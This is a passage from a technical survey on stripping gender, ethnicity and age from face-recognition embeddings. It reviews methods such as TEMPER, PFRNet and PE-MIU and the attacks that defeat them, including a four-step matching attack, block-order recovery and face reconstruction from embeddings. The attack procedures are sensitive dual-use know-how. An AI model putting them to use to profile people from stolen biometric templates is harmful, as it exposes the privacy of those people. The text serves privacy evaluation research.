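| 10,000 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 50.4% | 50.9% |

The co-trained classifier's mean accuracy never exceeded 51.8%, while the new classifiers' mean accuracy on the stored embeddings never fell below 62.2%. Reporting log loss instead would not have exposed the problem, because at a weight of 1,000 the co-trained classifier's log loss on IJB-C was within 0.005 nats of a constant guess. A variant trained to hide ethnicity behaved the same way. Its co-trained classifier scored 25.5% on its training batches, while a new one scored 46.8% on RFW.

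### How an encoder defeats one classifier

An encoder can move the attribute to a direction that the classifier does not use. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and the classifier predicts gender from the first alone. If the encoder moves the difference between women and men to the second number, the classifier's accuracy falls to chance, but a new classifier can learn to predict gender from the second number. The original classifier can learn this too, but the encoder can then move the difference back. If training stops just after such a move, the classifier's final accuracy is at chance even though gender is still readable from the embedding.

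Stronger training against the classifier can increase leakage. Öztürk and colleagues trained a linear transform to 42 dimensions from random starting weights, without some of TEMPER's safeguards. When they raised the privacy weight from zero to 3, the accuracy of new classifiers at predicting gender rose from 66.3% to 74.0%. This might be because gender information shifted between directions, but the study does not establish the cause.

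The encoder can also raise the classifier's entropy by shrinking the differences between embeddings. Suppose women's embeddings are r = +1 and men's are r = −1, and the classifier gives "woman" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²ʳ), which is 88% for women and 12% for men. If the encoder shrinks the values to ±0.01, the probabilities become 50.5% and 49.5%, close to maximum entropy. The classifier could restore the original probabilities by multiplying its weight by 100, but that can take many updates.

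Scaling every embedding to length 1 undoes simple shrinking, but the encoder can still make the differences between embeddings small by adding a large constant. For example, the embeddings (100, +1) and (100, −1) become about (1, +0.01) and (1, −0.01) after scaling. In the experimental variant with a privacy weight of 1,000, the part common to all the means was 12.4 times as large as their spread for gender and 30.0 times for ethnicity. The weak perceptron described earlier labelled every face male when given these gender embeddings.

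The third way uses the noise. Let μ(X) be the vector of means for the original embedding X, and let σ be the noise level, assumed constant. The noisy sample is Z = μ(X) + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. Öztürk and colleagues prove that

$$I(C;Z)\;\le\;\frac12\sum_j\log_2\left(1+\frac{\operatorname{Var}[\mu_j(X)]}{\sigma^2}\right)\ \text{bits}.$$

The sample depends on the attribute only through the means, so it can't contain more information about the attribute than about the means. Each term of the sum limits the information that one coordinate can carry through the noise. Multiplying all the means by a factor ζ between 0 and 1 multiplies their variances by ζ², which brings the limit towards zero. But the stored embedding does not change, because the factor cancels:

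$$\frac{\zeta\mu(X)}{\lVert\zeta\mu(X)\rVert}=\frac{\mu(X)}{\lVert\mu(X)\rVert}.$$

In one dimension, suppose women and men are equally common, the mean is +m for women and −m for men, and σ = 1. Scaling to length 1 makes the stored embedding +1 for every woman and −1 for every man, however small m is.

| m | Information in the sample, at most | Best accuracy from the sample | Best accuracy from the stored embedding |
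|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 bits | 84.1% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.007 bits | 54.0% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 bits | 50.4% | 100% |

The encoder in the experiment did much the same. At a privacy weight of 1,000, almost every noise level was at the lowest value the software allowed, 0.135, but the median spread of the means was only 0.029. At a weight of 10, however, a new classifier still predicted gender from the noisy samples with 75.6% accuracy, so noise alone does not explain the co-trained classifier's failure to use the gender information in them.

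### When the attribute is correlated with the task

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) found a problem that can occur even when the co-trained classifier keeps up with the encoder. Their example is an encoder meant to support predictions of profession without using gender.

Kumar and colleagues assume conditions that should make removal easy. The input to the encoder is fixed and has separate coordinates for profession and gender. Each set of coordinates is enough for a linear classifier to predict its own label perfectly. Training maximises the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. However, they also assume that profession and gender are correlated, so that for the examples nearest the boundary, the other set of coordinates also separates the two classes. They prove that a gender probe then gives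 some weight to profession because this widens its margin, even though it doesn't improve accuracy. An encoder trained to defeat such a probe may therefore remove useful information about profession.

The profession classifier has the same incentive to use gender. For example, four people might have these coordinates:

| Person | Profession coordinate | Gender coordinate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
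| Woman, engineer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Man, engineer | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Man, teacher | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Woman, teacher | −3 | 1 | −2 |

An encoder that outputs only the profession coordinate has a margin of 1. One that outputs the sum has a margin of 2/√2 = 1.41, divided by √2 to put both on the same scale. A linear gender classifier with its cutoff at zero gets two of the four people right with either encoder, so its score can't distinguish them. The profession task favours the encoder that uses gender because its margin is larger.

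Kumar and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such an encoder always exists. Under further assumptions about the examples near the boundaries, it also has a lower combined adversarial loss than the encoder that ignores gender. The theorem covers linear encoders and binary labels, so it does not apply directly to face recognition with thousands of identities.

Their experiments with language models did not need these assumptions. On two sets of tweets, adversarial training did not significantly reduce the classifier's reliance on the author's gender or race. In another experiment, the classifier had to detect contradictions between sentences without relying on negation words such as "never". The classifier hardly relied on these words at the start, but adversarial training made it rely on them more.

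### Information that a model contains but does not use

Whether a model uses an attribute is a separate question from whether its embeddings reveal it. In the table of four people, the sum uses the gender coordinate but reveals nothing about gender, because each value belongs to one woman and one man. The profession coordinate does not use gender, but its value is different for each person, so a nonlinear probe can recover everyone's gender from it.

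Models can also contain information their task does not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. When they tested one encoder on sentences in both tenses, a probe still predicted tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for an encoder trained on the same amount of data without this restriction.

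Much of this information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. For the same type of encoder trained on the full dataset, replacing these vectors with random ones lowered the probe's accuracy for tense from 82.5% to 61.4%.

A successful probe is therefore weak evidence about how a model makes decisions. Kumar and colleagues object to Elazar and Goldberg's conclusion that adversarial removal had failed on these grounds, since the sentiment classifier might have ignored the racial information in its input. This objection matters if the goal is to stop a classifier from using race, but much less if the goal is to prevent leakage, because someone who steals face embeddings can predict gender from them whether or not the matching software uses it.

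### How well the remedies work

One remedy is to train the encoder against several classifiers at once, because fooling them all is harder than fooling one. With five classifiers instead of one, Elazar and Goldberg reduced a new classifier's accuracy for race from 56.0% to 54.8% on the sentiment encoder. On the mention encoders, it fell from 58.5% to 54.1% for gender and from 57.3% to 55.7% for age. With two classifiers, accuracy for race was 57.4%, worse than with one, and with ten the encoder could not learn its main task. Larger classifiers and higher privacy weights helped only in some cases.

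For faces, PASS uses an ensemble of classifiers and retrains them one at a time, so the others still penalise directions used earlier. In the 2026 comparison, new classifiers still predicted gender with at least 91.0% accuracy at every PASS setting. At the setting with the lowest leakage, PASS rejected 23.5% of same-person comparisons at a false match rate of about 10⁻³, up from 2.3% without removal.

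TEMPER stores protected embeddings from the 256 most recent batches and trains its classifier on a mixture of old and new ones, to stop the attribute from returning to earlier directions. Öztürk and colleagues found little benefit from this. In a version of TEMPER without the autoencoder, adding the stored embeddings changed gender leakage from 52.4% to 52.6% and lowered the true match rate at a false match rate of 10⁻³ from 84.0% to 81.1%. For ethnicity, both leakage and the true match rate rose slightly.

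An encoder can defeat a co-trained classifier by shrinking or shifting the embeddings, or by masking the attribute with noise. Standardising the classifier's inputs prevents the first, and training it on the stored embedding rather than a noisy sample prevents the second. Öztürk and colleagues made both changes to a nonlinear encoder with 480 dimensions, at a privacy weight of 3. Gender leakage fell from 87.4% to 61.8%, but the true match rate fell from 84.1% to 20.1%, too low for the method to be useful.

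TEMPER's better results depend heavily on reducing the number of dimensions with a linear transform initialized from the leading principal components. With 42 dimensions and a privacy weight of 30, gender leakage was 65.8% when the transform started from random weights and 51.7% when it started from the principal components. Much of the reduction needs no adversarial training, since keeping only 22 principal components lowers gender leakage from 96.0% to 58.4%. Training against the classifier lowers it further, to 52.2%.

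Training new classifiers after the method is finished gives a fairer measure of what remains, and these should include types that differ from the co-trained one. When Öztürk and colleagues raised the privacy weight of the 480-dimensional encoder to 30, a new perceptron scored 50.0% for gender, while a vote among the 51 nearest neighbours scored 64.3%. Training had made gender undetectable by a new neural network as well as by the co-trained one, although the true match rate was by then only 0.4%.

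New classifiers can also share a weakness with the co-trained one if they learn from the same photographs, as the usual probes in the 2026 comparison do. At one TEMPER setting with 128 dimensions, those probes predicted ethnicity on RFW with 36.2% accuracy. Probes trained on half the people in RFW and tested on the other half reached 53.4%, although they learned from fewer than 20,000 labelled embeddings instead of about 3 million.

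## Inferring the attribute by comparing protected embeddings

An attacker can infer a target's gender by using the recognition system's own comparison rule to find the labelled people whose protected embeddings most resemble the target's. If most of them are women, the target is probably a woman too. Unlike a probe, this attack doesn't have to be trained on examples to learn what women's protected embeddings have in common. *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021) proposed this matching attack and recommended it for every future evaluation of a removal method.

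### Why lookalikes share an attribute

Face recognition systems give two strangers a higher similarity score, on average, when they share a gender or ethnicity, and so confuse them more easily. Researchers call this effect broad homogeneity. The higher the score of two strangers, the more likely they are to have the same gender.

A removal method must keep recognition working, so pictures of the same person must still get high similarity scores. Osorio-Roig and colleagues argue that strangers who scored as similar before protection will therefore mostly do so afterwards, and that the people most similar to a target will still tend to share the target's gender. On the LFW dataset, same-gender strangers still scored slightly higher than mixed-gender pairs after either of the two methods they tested.

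This argument is plausible but not conclusive, because a method could keep the same error rates while changing which strangers resemble each other. TEMPER seems to do this for gender, with some loss of recognition accuracy. Öztürk and colleagues' probes include a nearest-neighbour vote, which ranks people by almost the same cosine similarity as the system does. At one setting, no probe exceeded 52.5% for gender, yet the system accepted 82.4% of same-person comparisons at a false match rate of 10⁻³, down from 97.6% without protection.

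A failed matching attack doesn't show that the attribute is absent. Many researchers have predicted gender accurately from iris images, but Osorio-Roig and colleagues cite a study of commercial iris recognition systems that found no broad homogeneity, the tendency for different people who share a demographic attribute to get higher similarity scores.

### From an intercepted embedding to a guess

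The attacker needs a protected embedding, a working copy of the protection software and some labelled photographs of other people. The attacker doesn't need to know how the software works. The attack has four steps:

1. Pass the labelled photographs through the encoder and the protection method.
2. Compare the target with each resulting embedding, using the system's own rule.
3. Keep the highest scores.
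4. Guess the attribute by a vote or an average.

In a vote, the attacker picks the most common label among the *n* best matches. To average, the attacker computes the mean of the *n* best scores for each gender and picks the gender with the higher mean. Suppose the three best scores are 0.41, 0.38 and 0.35 among women and 0.44, 0.30 and 0.28 among men. The best match is a man, but the means are 0.38 for women and 0.34 for men, so the attacker guesses "woman". The labelled set should have about as many women as men, because a larger group produces more high scores by chance.

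### What PFRNet and PE-MIU do

Osorio-Roig and colleagues attacked two methods that work very differently. Bortolato, Ivanovska and colleagues introduced PFRNet in 2020 in *Learning privacy-enhancing face representations through feature disentanglement*. One of its networks turns a 512-number embedding into an identity code of 496 numbers, and another produces an attribute code of 16. A decoder learns to reconstruct the embedding from both codes, but the system stores only the identity code z. To keep gender out of it, training penalises

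$$L_\alpha=\left\lVert\langle z^{\alpha}\rangle_{\text{women}}-\langle z^{\alpha}\rangle_{\text{men}}\right\rVert,\qquad \alpha=1,2,$$

where the brackets stand for an average over a batch and the power applies to each coordinate separately. The penalty is zero if women and men have the same average and the same mean square on every coordinate. A further term pushes the attribute codes of women and men apart, which encourages the network to store gender there.

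When both classes have the same averages, linear predictors can't infer the attribute, as with LEACE. Making their mean squares equal as well adds little protection. In the earlier example, where the attribute was the product of two random signs, both classes have averages of 0 and mean squares of 1, so PFRNet's penalty would be zero even though multiplying the signs recovers the attribute exactly.

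In the original tests, PFRNet raised a classifier's gender error from 4.9% to 41.4% on LFW and from 14.5% to 50.2% on Adience. The equal error rate for recognition rose only from 1.8% to 2.8% on LFW and from 5.6% to 6.4% on Adience. But according to Öztürk and colleagues, the classifier was a logistic regression, a kind of predictor that fails when the genders' average embeddings are equal.

The other method, *PE-MIU* (2020), cuts each embedding into blocks and stores them in a random order chosen separately for each embedding. Its designers split embeddings of 128 numbers into eight blocks of 16. To compare two embeddings, the system pairs each block of one with a block of the other so that the total distance between paired blocks is as small as possible, then computes the cosine similarity of the realigned embeddings. The method needs no training or attribute labels. In the original study,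 gender accuracy on LFW fell from 89.5% to 50.2%, while the equal error rate rose only from 0.49% to 0.56%.

### Results across datasets

Osorio-Roig and colleagues got the PFRNet embeddings from Bortolato and colleagues and generated the PE-MIU ones with PE-MIU's public software. For the attacker's set, they chose one high-quality picture per person and equal numbers of women and men. The target always came from a different dataset, and they dropped pairs of datasets that shared people.

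They also trained four ordinary classifiers on the same protected embeddings, one using nearest neighbours and three using support vector machines. The table compares the best of these with the version of matching that averages the ten best scores for each gender.

| Method | Attacker's dataset | Target's dataset | Best classifier | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFRNet | LFW | Adience | 79.7% | 83.6% |
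| PFRNet | Adience | CelebA | 63.2% | 81.4% |
| PFRNet | Adience | LFW | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| PFRNet | CelebA | Adience | 86.0% | 72.4% |
| PE-MIU | LFW | Adience | 64.1% | 90.4% |
| PE-MIU | LFW | ColorFeret | 70.9% | 87.0% |
| PE-MIU | Adience | LFW | 63.1% | 89.0% |
| PE-MIU | Adience | ColorFeret | 62.1% | 83.1% |
| PE-MIU | ColorFeret | LFW | 57.6% | 93.9% |
| PE-MIU | ColorFeret | Adience | 59.2% | 87.8% |

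Matching averages about 89% on PE-MIU and 79% on PFRNet, while the best classifiers in the table average 63% and 76%. Matching is therefore a much stronger test of PE-MIU, but only a slightly stronger one of PFRNet. Osorio-Roig and colleagues instead compare matching with classifier averages of 52.37% and 65.22%, which makes the attack look equally important for both methods. Those averages come only from a support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel, in the two tests between LFW and Adience, where it was the weakest of the four classifiers. The researchers also left the classifiers at basic settings, so better tuning might narrow the gap further.

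With CelebA as the attacker's dataset, matching did worse than the best classifier. Osorio-Roig and colleagues suggest that PFRNet, which was trained on CelebA, hides gender better for people in its training data. This doesn't explain why the classifiers got their best result on PFRNet with the same dataset.

Voting among more matches improves gender inference only up to a point. For PE-MIU embeddings from Adience and a labelled set from LFW, the single best match had the right gender 86.5% of the time. A vote among 11 matches was right 87.7% of the time, but a vote among 201 was right only 78.6% of the time, because people further down the ranking resemble the target less. If the 11 matches had each been right 86.5% of the time and had erred independently, the vote would have been right 99.8% of the time. The much smaller gain suggests that the errors are correlated. For example, a man whose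 embedding lies among women's gets several wrong votes.

The researchers also drew two-dimensional maps of the embeddings. Women's and men's embeddings formed separate clusters before protection, but not after protection with either method. A map without clusters is therefore poor evidence that the embeddings no longer contain information about gender.

### Why realigning the blocks makes the difference

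Ordinary classifiers rely on each coordinate meaning the same thing in every embedding, which is no longer true after shuffling. Suppose two women have the embeddings (3, 0 | 0, 1) and (3, 1 | 0, 1), where the bar separates two blocks. Their cosine similarity is 0.95. If PE-MIU stores the first as (0, 1 | 3, 0) and leaves the second in order, a direct comparison gives only 0.10. PE-MIU's comparison rule pairs the closest blocks, (3, 0) with (3, 1) and (0, 1) with (0, 1), which brings the similarity back to 0.95.

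The system must be able to undo the effect of shuffling to recognise anyone. An attacker with the same software can undo it too, and then sees nearly the same ranking of lookalikes as on unprotected embeddings. PFRNet uses ordinary cosine similarity, so matching its embeddings is another nearest-neighbour vote, which fits the smaller advantage that matching had there.

### Recovering the order of the blocks

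An attacker may not need another person's embedding to put the blocks back in order. Öztürk and colleagues showed in 2026 that the values in the blocks can also reveal the order, although the original work on PE-MIU held that only an unmodified embedding of the same person could. The coordinates of an embedding are correlated, within blocks and between them, and these correlations are the same for every face, so the contents of a block give clues to where it belongs.

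Their attack first trains a classifier to predict a block's position from its values, using 200,000 unprotected embeddings of other people. It then finds the most probable arrangement that gives each block its own position. It compares the result with a statistical model of normal embeddings and moves or swaps blocks until no swap makes the embedding look more normal. An ordinary probe can then read the reordered embedding.

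With eight blocks of 64 numbers, which have 40,320 possible orders, the attack placed over 99.9% of the blocks correctly. With 16 blocks of 32 numbers, which have about 2 × 10¹³ possible orders, it still placed 91.0% correctly. With smaller blocks, it placed few correctly.

The researchers also tried six attacks designed for shuffled blocks, including neural networks that treat the blocks as an unordered set. The table gives the highest balanced accuracy over all attacks, with the true match rate at a false match rate of 10⁻³.

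| Numbers per block | True match rate | Gender leakage | Ethnicity leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64.7% | 52.1% | 28.6% |
| 8 | 87.9% | 54.9% | 30.6% |
| 16 | 94.6% | 62.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 | 96.8% | 91.1% | 79.7% |
| 64 | 97.6% | 95.6% | 88.1% |
| Unprotected | 97.6% | 96.0% | 90.0% |

With blocks of 32 or more numbers, leakage is within 11 percentage points of the unprotected level. Ordinary probes would have missed much of this leakage. With blocks of 32, their best score for ethnicity was 41.9%, compared with 79.7% once the attacker had recovered the order.

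Small blocks look much safer, with blocks of four bringing gender leakage near chance and ethnicity leakage to slightly above the study's threshold. But they harm recognition, because the system has so many blocks to choose from that it can pair them well even when the faces belong to different people. The average similarity between different people rises from 0.003 to 0.865.

The low figures for small blocks may understate how much PE-MIU reveals, because the nearest-neighbour probe in this comparison did not realign the blocks. One attack used PE-MIU's comparison rule, but it compared each target with an average embedding for each class, not with individual people. It scored at most 54.2% for gender at any block size, even with blocks of 64, where gender was almost fully readable. A vote among individual lookalikes, which worked very well in 2021, might find more. With blocks of eight,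 the system still accepts 87.9% of same-person comparisons, so the realigned similarities evidently retain a lot of information.

### Removing an attribute and hiding it

A method removes an attribute if the protected embedding no longer contains much information about it, so nobody can recover it, no matter what they know or how well they train a probe. A method hides the attribute if the information is still there but is hard to use without a secret or the right procedure. Hiding reduces the information some attackers can use, but the mutual information between the embedding and the attribute can stay high.

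PE-MIU with large blocks hides gender by shuffling the embedding, but every number of the original is still stored. Anyone who can work out the order can recover the whole embedding, including the gender information. Ordinary probes scored low because they handle shuffled embeddings poorly.

PFRNet was meant to remove gender, but in the 2026 re-test it did so only by making the embeddings useless for recognition. Because no public code exists, Öztürk and colleagues rebuilt it from the original description, then varied the weight of its penalties. At every weight that left recognition usable, the best probe predicted gender with at least 92.9% accuracy and ethnicity with at least 88.5%. At the highest of these weights for gender, even a linear probe reached 84.8%, compared with 65.1% on unprotected embeddings. A weight three times higher lowered gender leakage to 53.5%, but the true match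 rate fell below 0.1% because the embeddings of different people had become nearly identical (representation collapse).

### Template protection, noise and encryption

Kaushik and colleagues compared PolyProtect (a form of template protection), compression to 64 numbers, random noise (a form of differential privacy) and homomorphic encryption. The table gives the AUC they obtained for each attribute with ArcFace embeddings of CelebSet (chance is 0.5).

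| Protection | Correct identification | Gender AUC | Age AUC | Ethnicity AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| PolyProtect | 99.4% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Compression | 97.9% | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Noise | 1.3% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Compression and encryption | 97.8% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Gender, age and ethnicity all remained predictable after PolyProtect or compression. Gender accuracy was 98.1% without protection, 97.4% with PolyProtect and 98.0% with compression. In a separate test, classifiers predicted gender with 84.1% accuracy from embeddings shuffled by PE-MIU. As with the age results, these accuracies may overstate what an attacker could learn about strangers, because the study does not say that it trained and tested on different people.

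Kaushik and colleagues also list noise among the methods that leak substantial information, but most of their figures contradict this. Gender accuracy with noise was 49.5%, and all three AUCs were close to chance. On the Chicago Face Database, ethnicity accuracy was still 77.8% but the AUC was 0.51, the same kind of mismatch as for age.

The noise was too large. They set the sensitivity to 2, the greatest possible distance between two embeddings of length 1, and found the most privacy at a privacy budget of 0.1 or less. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity divided by the budget, so it was at least 20 per coordinate, a standard deviation of about 28. A typical coordinate of a 512-number embedding of length 1 is about 0.04. Noise more than 600 times larger than that removes gender along with the other information in the embedding. The identification rate of 1.3% is about what guessing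 among CelebSet's 80 people would achieve.

Encryption was the only protection in the table that kept identification working and reduced the attribute classifiers to chance. But this is weak evidence that encryption is secure, because the researchers trained support vector machines on the character codes of the encrypted text, and such classifiers would probably fail against a badly flawed cipher too. The difficulty of breaking the cipher is still a better reason to trust encryption. Encryption is also slow. Computing one cosine similarity on encrypted embeddings took about 9.5 seconds with 512 numbers and 1.1 seconds with 64.

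### When the attacker knows the secret

Methods that hide an attribute are only as safe as the secret they depend on.

| Protection | Secret | What an attacker who knows it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension reduction, PFRNet, TEMPER | None | Nothing new, because the tests already let the attacker use the method |
| PE-MIU | The order of the blocks, or the random seed behind it | Restore the original embedding |
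| Noise | The noise, or its random seed | Subtract the noise and recover the original embedding |
| Keyed transforms such as PolyProtect | The user's parameters | Transform labelled photographs in the same way and run the matching attack |
| Homomorphic encryption | The private key | Decrypt the embedding and train any probe on such embeddings |

Kaushik and colleagues apply PolyProtect on top of encryption so that some protection remains if the private key leaks. This may make the original embedding harder to reconstruct, but it would do little to hide the attributes. When they applied compression and PolyProtect without encryption, classifiers still predicted gender with 96.3% accuracy, age with 87.3% and ethnicity with 98.4%.

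An attacker without the key may still be able to use the system. Osorio-Roig and colleagues point out that the attacker can submit labelled photographs to a system that uses a keyed transform and collect the scores. An encrypted system that returned decrypted scores to anyone who submitted a photograph would have the same weakness.

Returning only "match" or "no match" gives limited protection, because a false match also reveals a lookalike. In all ten tests, when the threshold was set for a false match rate of 10⁻³, the most similar stranger in the attacker's set passed it for at least 99% of targets. At 10⁻⁵, the share ranged from almost zero to 61%, depending on the datasets. A stricter threshold makes the attack harder but also rejects more legitimate users. Limiting how many photographs one person can submit would hinder the attack without rejecting more of them.

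## Decoding the embedding to see whether the attribute reappears

A reconstruction check decodes the embedding into a face, or into an unprotected embedding, and tests whether the person's true gender, age or ethnicity reappears, whereas probes and matching attacks produce a label. In an attribute swap, the tester also gives the decoder a wrong value for the attribute and checks whether the output matches it. In an inversion, the decoder receives only the embedding.

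### Supplying the wrong attribute

The attribute swap comes from image editing. In *Fader Networks*, Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017) wanted to change one attribute of a photographed face, such as age or glasses, without changing the rest. Their encoder turns a photograph into a latent representation, and their decoder rebuilds the photograph from this representation and the attribute labels. The decoder always receives the true labels during training, but a user can supply different ones afterwards.

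Training for accurate reconstruction is not enough, because the decoder learns to ignore the labels. Let X be the photograph, Z its representation and C the attribute. The decoder with the lowest squared error outputs the average of all photographs that fit its inputs, so receiving the attribute lowers its error by

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert X-\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z]\rVert^2-\mathbb{E}\lVert X-\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z,C]\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\big\lVert \mathbb{E}[X\mid Z,C]-\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z]\big\rVert^2.$$

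If Z already determines C, the right-hand side is zero and the decoder gains nothing from the label. Lample and colleagues therefore trained the encoder against a co-trained classifier so that the decoder would have to get the attribute from the label.

They then showed the decoded faces to crowd workers, who judged whether each person had an open mouth, a smile or glasses. For comparison, they used IcGAN, an earlier system that does not train the representation adversarially in this way. The table gives the share of answers that matched the value given to the decoder.

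| System | Value supplied | Mouth | Smile | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fader Networks | True | 91.8% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| Fader Networks | Wrong | 66.2% | 97.1% | 76.6% |
| IcGAN | True | 88.1% | 91.7% | 86.2% |
| IcGAN | Wrong | 10.1% | 9.9% | 47.5% |

IcGAN's faces kept their original mouth or smile about 90% of the time, whatever value the decoder received. Fader Networks' faces mostly matched the supplied value, but about a third of the mouths didn't change. Lample and colleagues also used Fader Networks to swap gender and age, but they show only example pictures of these swaps. *Towards Reducing Bias in Gender Classification* (2019) uses the same design with race as the hidden attribute.

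### What a swap can show

If the decoded image keeps the true attribute even when the decoder is given a different label, the representation contains that attribute. IcGAN produced the supplied expression about 92% of the time when it matched the true expression and 10% of the time when it didn't. The decoder received the same two labels in both tests, so the difference must come from the representation.

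The best way to test for gender is to give the decoder the value "woman" for everyone and compare its outputs for women and men. With only two classes, always supplying the wrong value reveals the true one, so a decoder could reverse its input and appear to have recovered gender from the embedding.

Even if the output follows the supplied label, the embedding may still contain the attribute. Suppose one pixel shows gender, as +1 or −1, and the embedding contains a copy of that pixel that is wrong for 10% of people. The supplied label is always right in training, so the best decoder copies it and ignores the less reliable copy in the embedding. When the label is swapped, the output follows it every time, yet a probe can read gender from the embedding with 90% accuracy.

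A decoder that ignores its attribute input can still expose a leak, because any true attribute in its output must have come from the embedding. But if the decoder produces similar faces for everyone, the test is uninformative. The tester can detect this problem by supplying the true attribute values and checking whether they are visible in the output.

A tester could also apply the swap to PFRNet and TEMPER by giving their decoders one person's identity code and another person's attribute code. TEMPER would need a new decoder for this, because Öztürk and colleagues train theirs on a noisy sample, and the noise can hide an attribute that the stored embedding reveals.

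### The conditional autoencoder of October 2026

Simai and colleagues use a decoder like the one in Fader Networks, but they apply it to language-model representations instead of photographs and replace the co-trained classifier with an HSIC penalty. They prove that, under the conditions of their independence theorem and one further assumption, swapping the attribute value makes the decoder output exactly the representation that the same input would have had with the other value.

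The further assumption is that the information unrelated to the attribute can't be rearranged without changing its distribution. Suppose this information is a single trait, +1 or −1 with equal probability. An encoder could store the trait unchanged for women and with its sign reversed for men. The stored value would be independent of gender, and a decoder given the true gender could recover the trait. But swapping the gender given to the decoder would also reverse the trait, so a swap that changes other features doesn't prove a leak.

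Simai and colleagues tested the swap on biographies, using a gender classifier trained on the original representations. For three language models, the classifier assigned at least 99.45% of the swapped representations to the gender supplied to the decoder. When the decoder received the true gender, the classifier assigned at most 0.16% to the other gender, which shows that the decoder was using its attribute input.

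Further experiments show that this proves little about removal. One experiment swapped gender in the representation from which Llama-2-7B predicts the next word. The model then gave higher probability to words of the supplied gender in 99.2% of cases, but newly trained classifiers still recovered the original gender from the swapped representations with 63.3% accuracy, down from 78.1% before the swap. (Men make up 53.7% of the dataset.) With activation addition, a simpler method that adds a fixed vector to the representation, the model gave higher probability to words of the supplied gender in 92.6% of cases, while classifiers recovered the original gender with 99.3% accuracy.

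They also ran a simulation in which the correct result of each swap was known. As they made the attribute depend more strongly on the other information, a classifier still labeled every swap successful, but the squared distance from the correct result rose from 0.011 to 0.206. Without any swap, the distance would have been about 1.5.

The result of a direct independence test can depend on sample size. In a test on tweets, with dialect as a proxy for race, a permutation test detected no dependence between the protected representation and the race label in any of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets. With 5,000 tweets per sample, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 samples, compared with about one expected by chance.

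### Inverting an embedding

To invert embeddings, an attacker passes ordinary photographs through the encoder and the protection method, then trains a decoder to recover each photograph from its protected embedding. Training the decoder requires no attribute labels. A person or an existing classifier can then judge the gender of the reconstructed face.

A reconstruction can't contain more information about the attribute than the embedding does. If reconstructions reveal the true gender of people outside the training data, the embedding leaks gender. The best probe on the embedding would do at least as well as any classifier on the reconstructions. But an attacker may find it easier to reconstruct faces than to train a probe, since face generators and gender classifiers are already available and were trained on far more photographs than the attacker could label.

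Recent attacks use such generators. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) started with a generator that produces a face from one encoder's embedding. They trained a small network to translate embeddings from other encoders into the form the generator takes as input. They then generated five faces for each of 1,000 CelebA-HQ photographs and used four recognition models to test whether each face matched the original person, at a false match rate of 1%.

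For six encoders, including four described as privacy-preserving, the models accepted between 67.6% and 84.4% of the generated faces on average. Without the translation step, the generator could not decode the embeddings but still produced faces, and the models accepted 5.3% to 7.5% of them. These rates are a better baseline than the nominal 1% because they include any resemblance the generator produces by itself.

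All these rates concern identity. Han and colleagues also report that gender and race remain visible when the attacker has only part of an embedding, but they judged this by looking at example pictures.

### When the generator supplies the missing attribute

A generator always produces a face, even if the embedding contains no information about gender or ethnicity. It fills in missing details with features that were common in its training data. When Han and colleagues deleted half of each embedding, an older decoder called FaceTI produced nearly the same standard face for different people. Each picture might still have looked like a successful reconstruction, and its gender would have been correct for many of those people.

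The best-known example involves *PULSE* (2020), which turns a low-resolution picture into a sharp face by searching among the faces a generator can produce. Given a low-resolution picture of Barack Obama, it produced a white man. An analysis cited by PULSE's developers found that 72.6% of the generator's pictures showed white people. *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (2020) gives more examples of PULSE changing a person's apparent gender or race.

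Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues measured the effect with cats and dogs in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021). When dogs made up 80% of the training pictures, PULSE rebuilt 80% of cats as dogs and only 2% of dogs as cats. When cats made up 80%, it rebuilt 98% of dogs as cats and 1% of cats as dogs.

They explain this with Bayes' rule. Suppose that 80% of animals are dogs, and that a blurred picture looks cat-like for two thirds of cats and one third of dogs. Even if the picture looks cat-like, the animal is probably a dog:

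$$P(\text{dog}\mid\text{cat-like})=\frac{0.8\times\frac13}{0.8\times\frac13+0.2\times\frac23}=\frac23.$$

A decoder that always picks the more probable animal therefore never draws a cat. Jalal and colleagues recommend posterior sampling, in which the decoder picks each possible picture with the probability that it is the right one. The table shows what three decoders would do with the same blurred pictures.

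| Decoder | Cats drawn as cats | Dogs drawn as dogs | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More probable animal | 0% | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Posterior sampling | 25.9% | 81.5% | 70.4% | 53.7% |
| More probable animal, assuming equal numbers | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The first decoder is right 80% of the time, but its output contains no information about the animal. The blurred pictures do contain that information, even though the first decoder fails to draw cats, because the third decoder gets two thirds of both animals right. A generator trained mostly on white faces can mislead a tester about ethnicity in the same two ways.

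A protection method can also deliberately exploit the generator's tendencies. *DecoyFace* (Ren, He et al., 2026) protects the intermediate features that a phone sends to a recognition server by replacing the part most useful for reconstruction with features from another person's face. More than 99.78% of the outputs from a decoder trained on the protected features were valid faces, but only 2.93% revealed the true identity. An attacker would see a convincing picture of the wrong person and might not realise that the features were protected.

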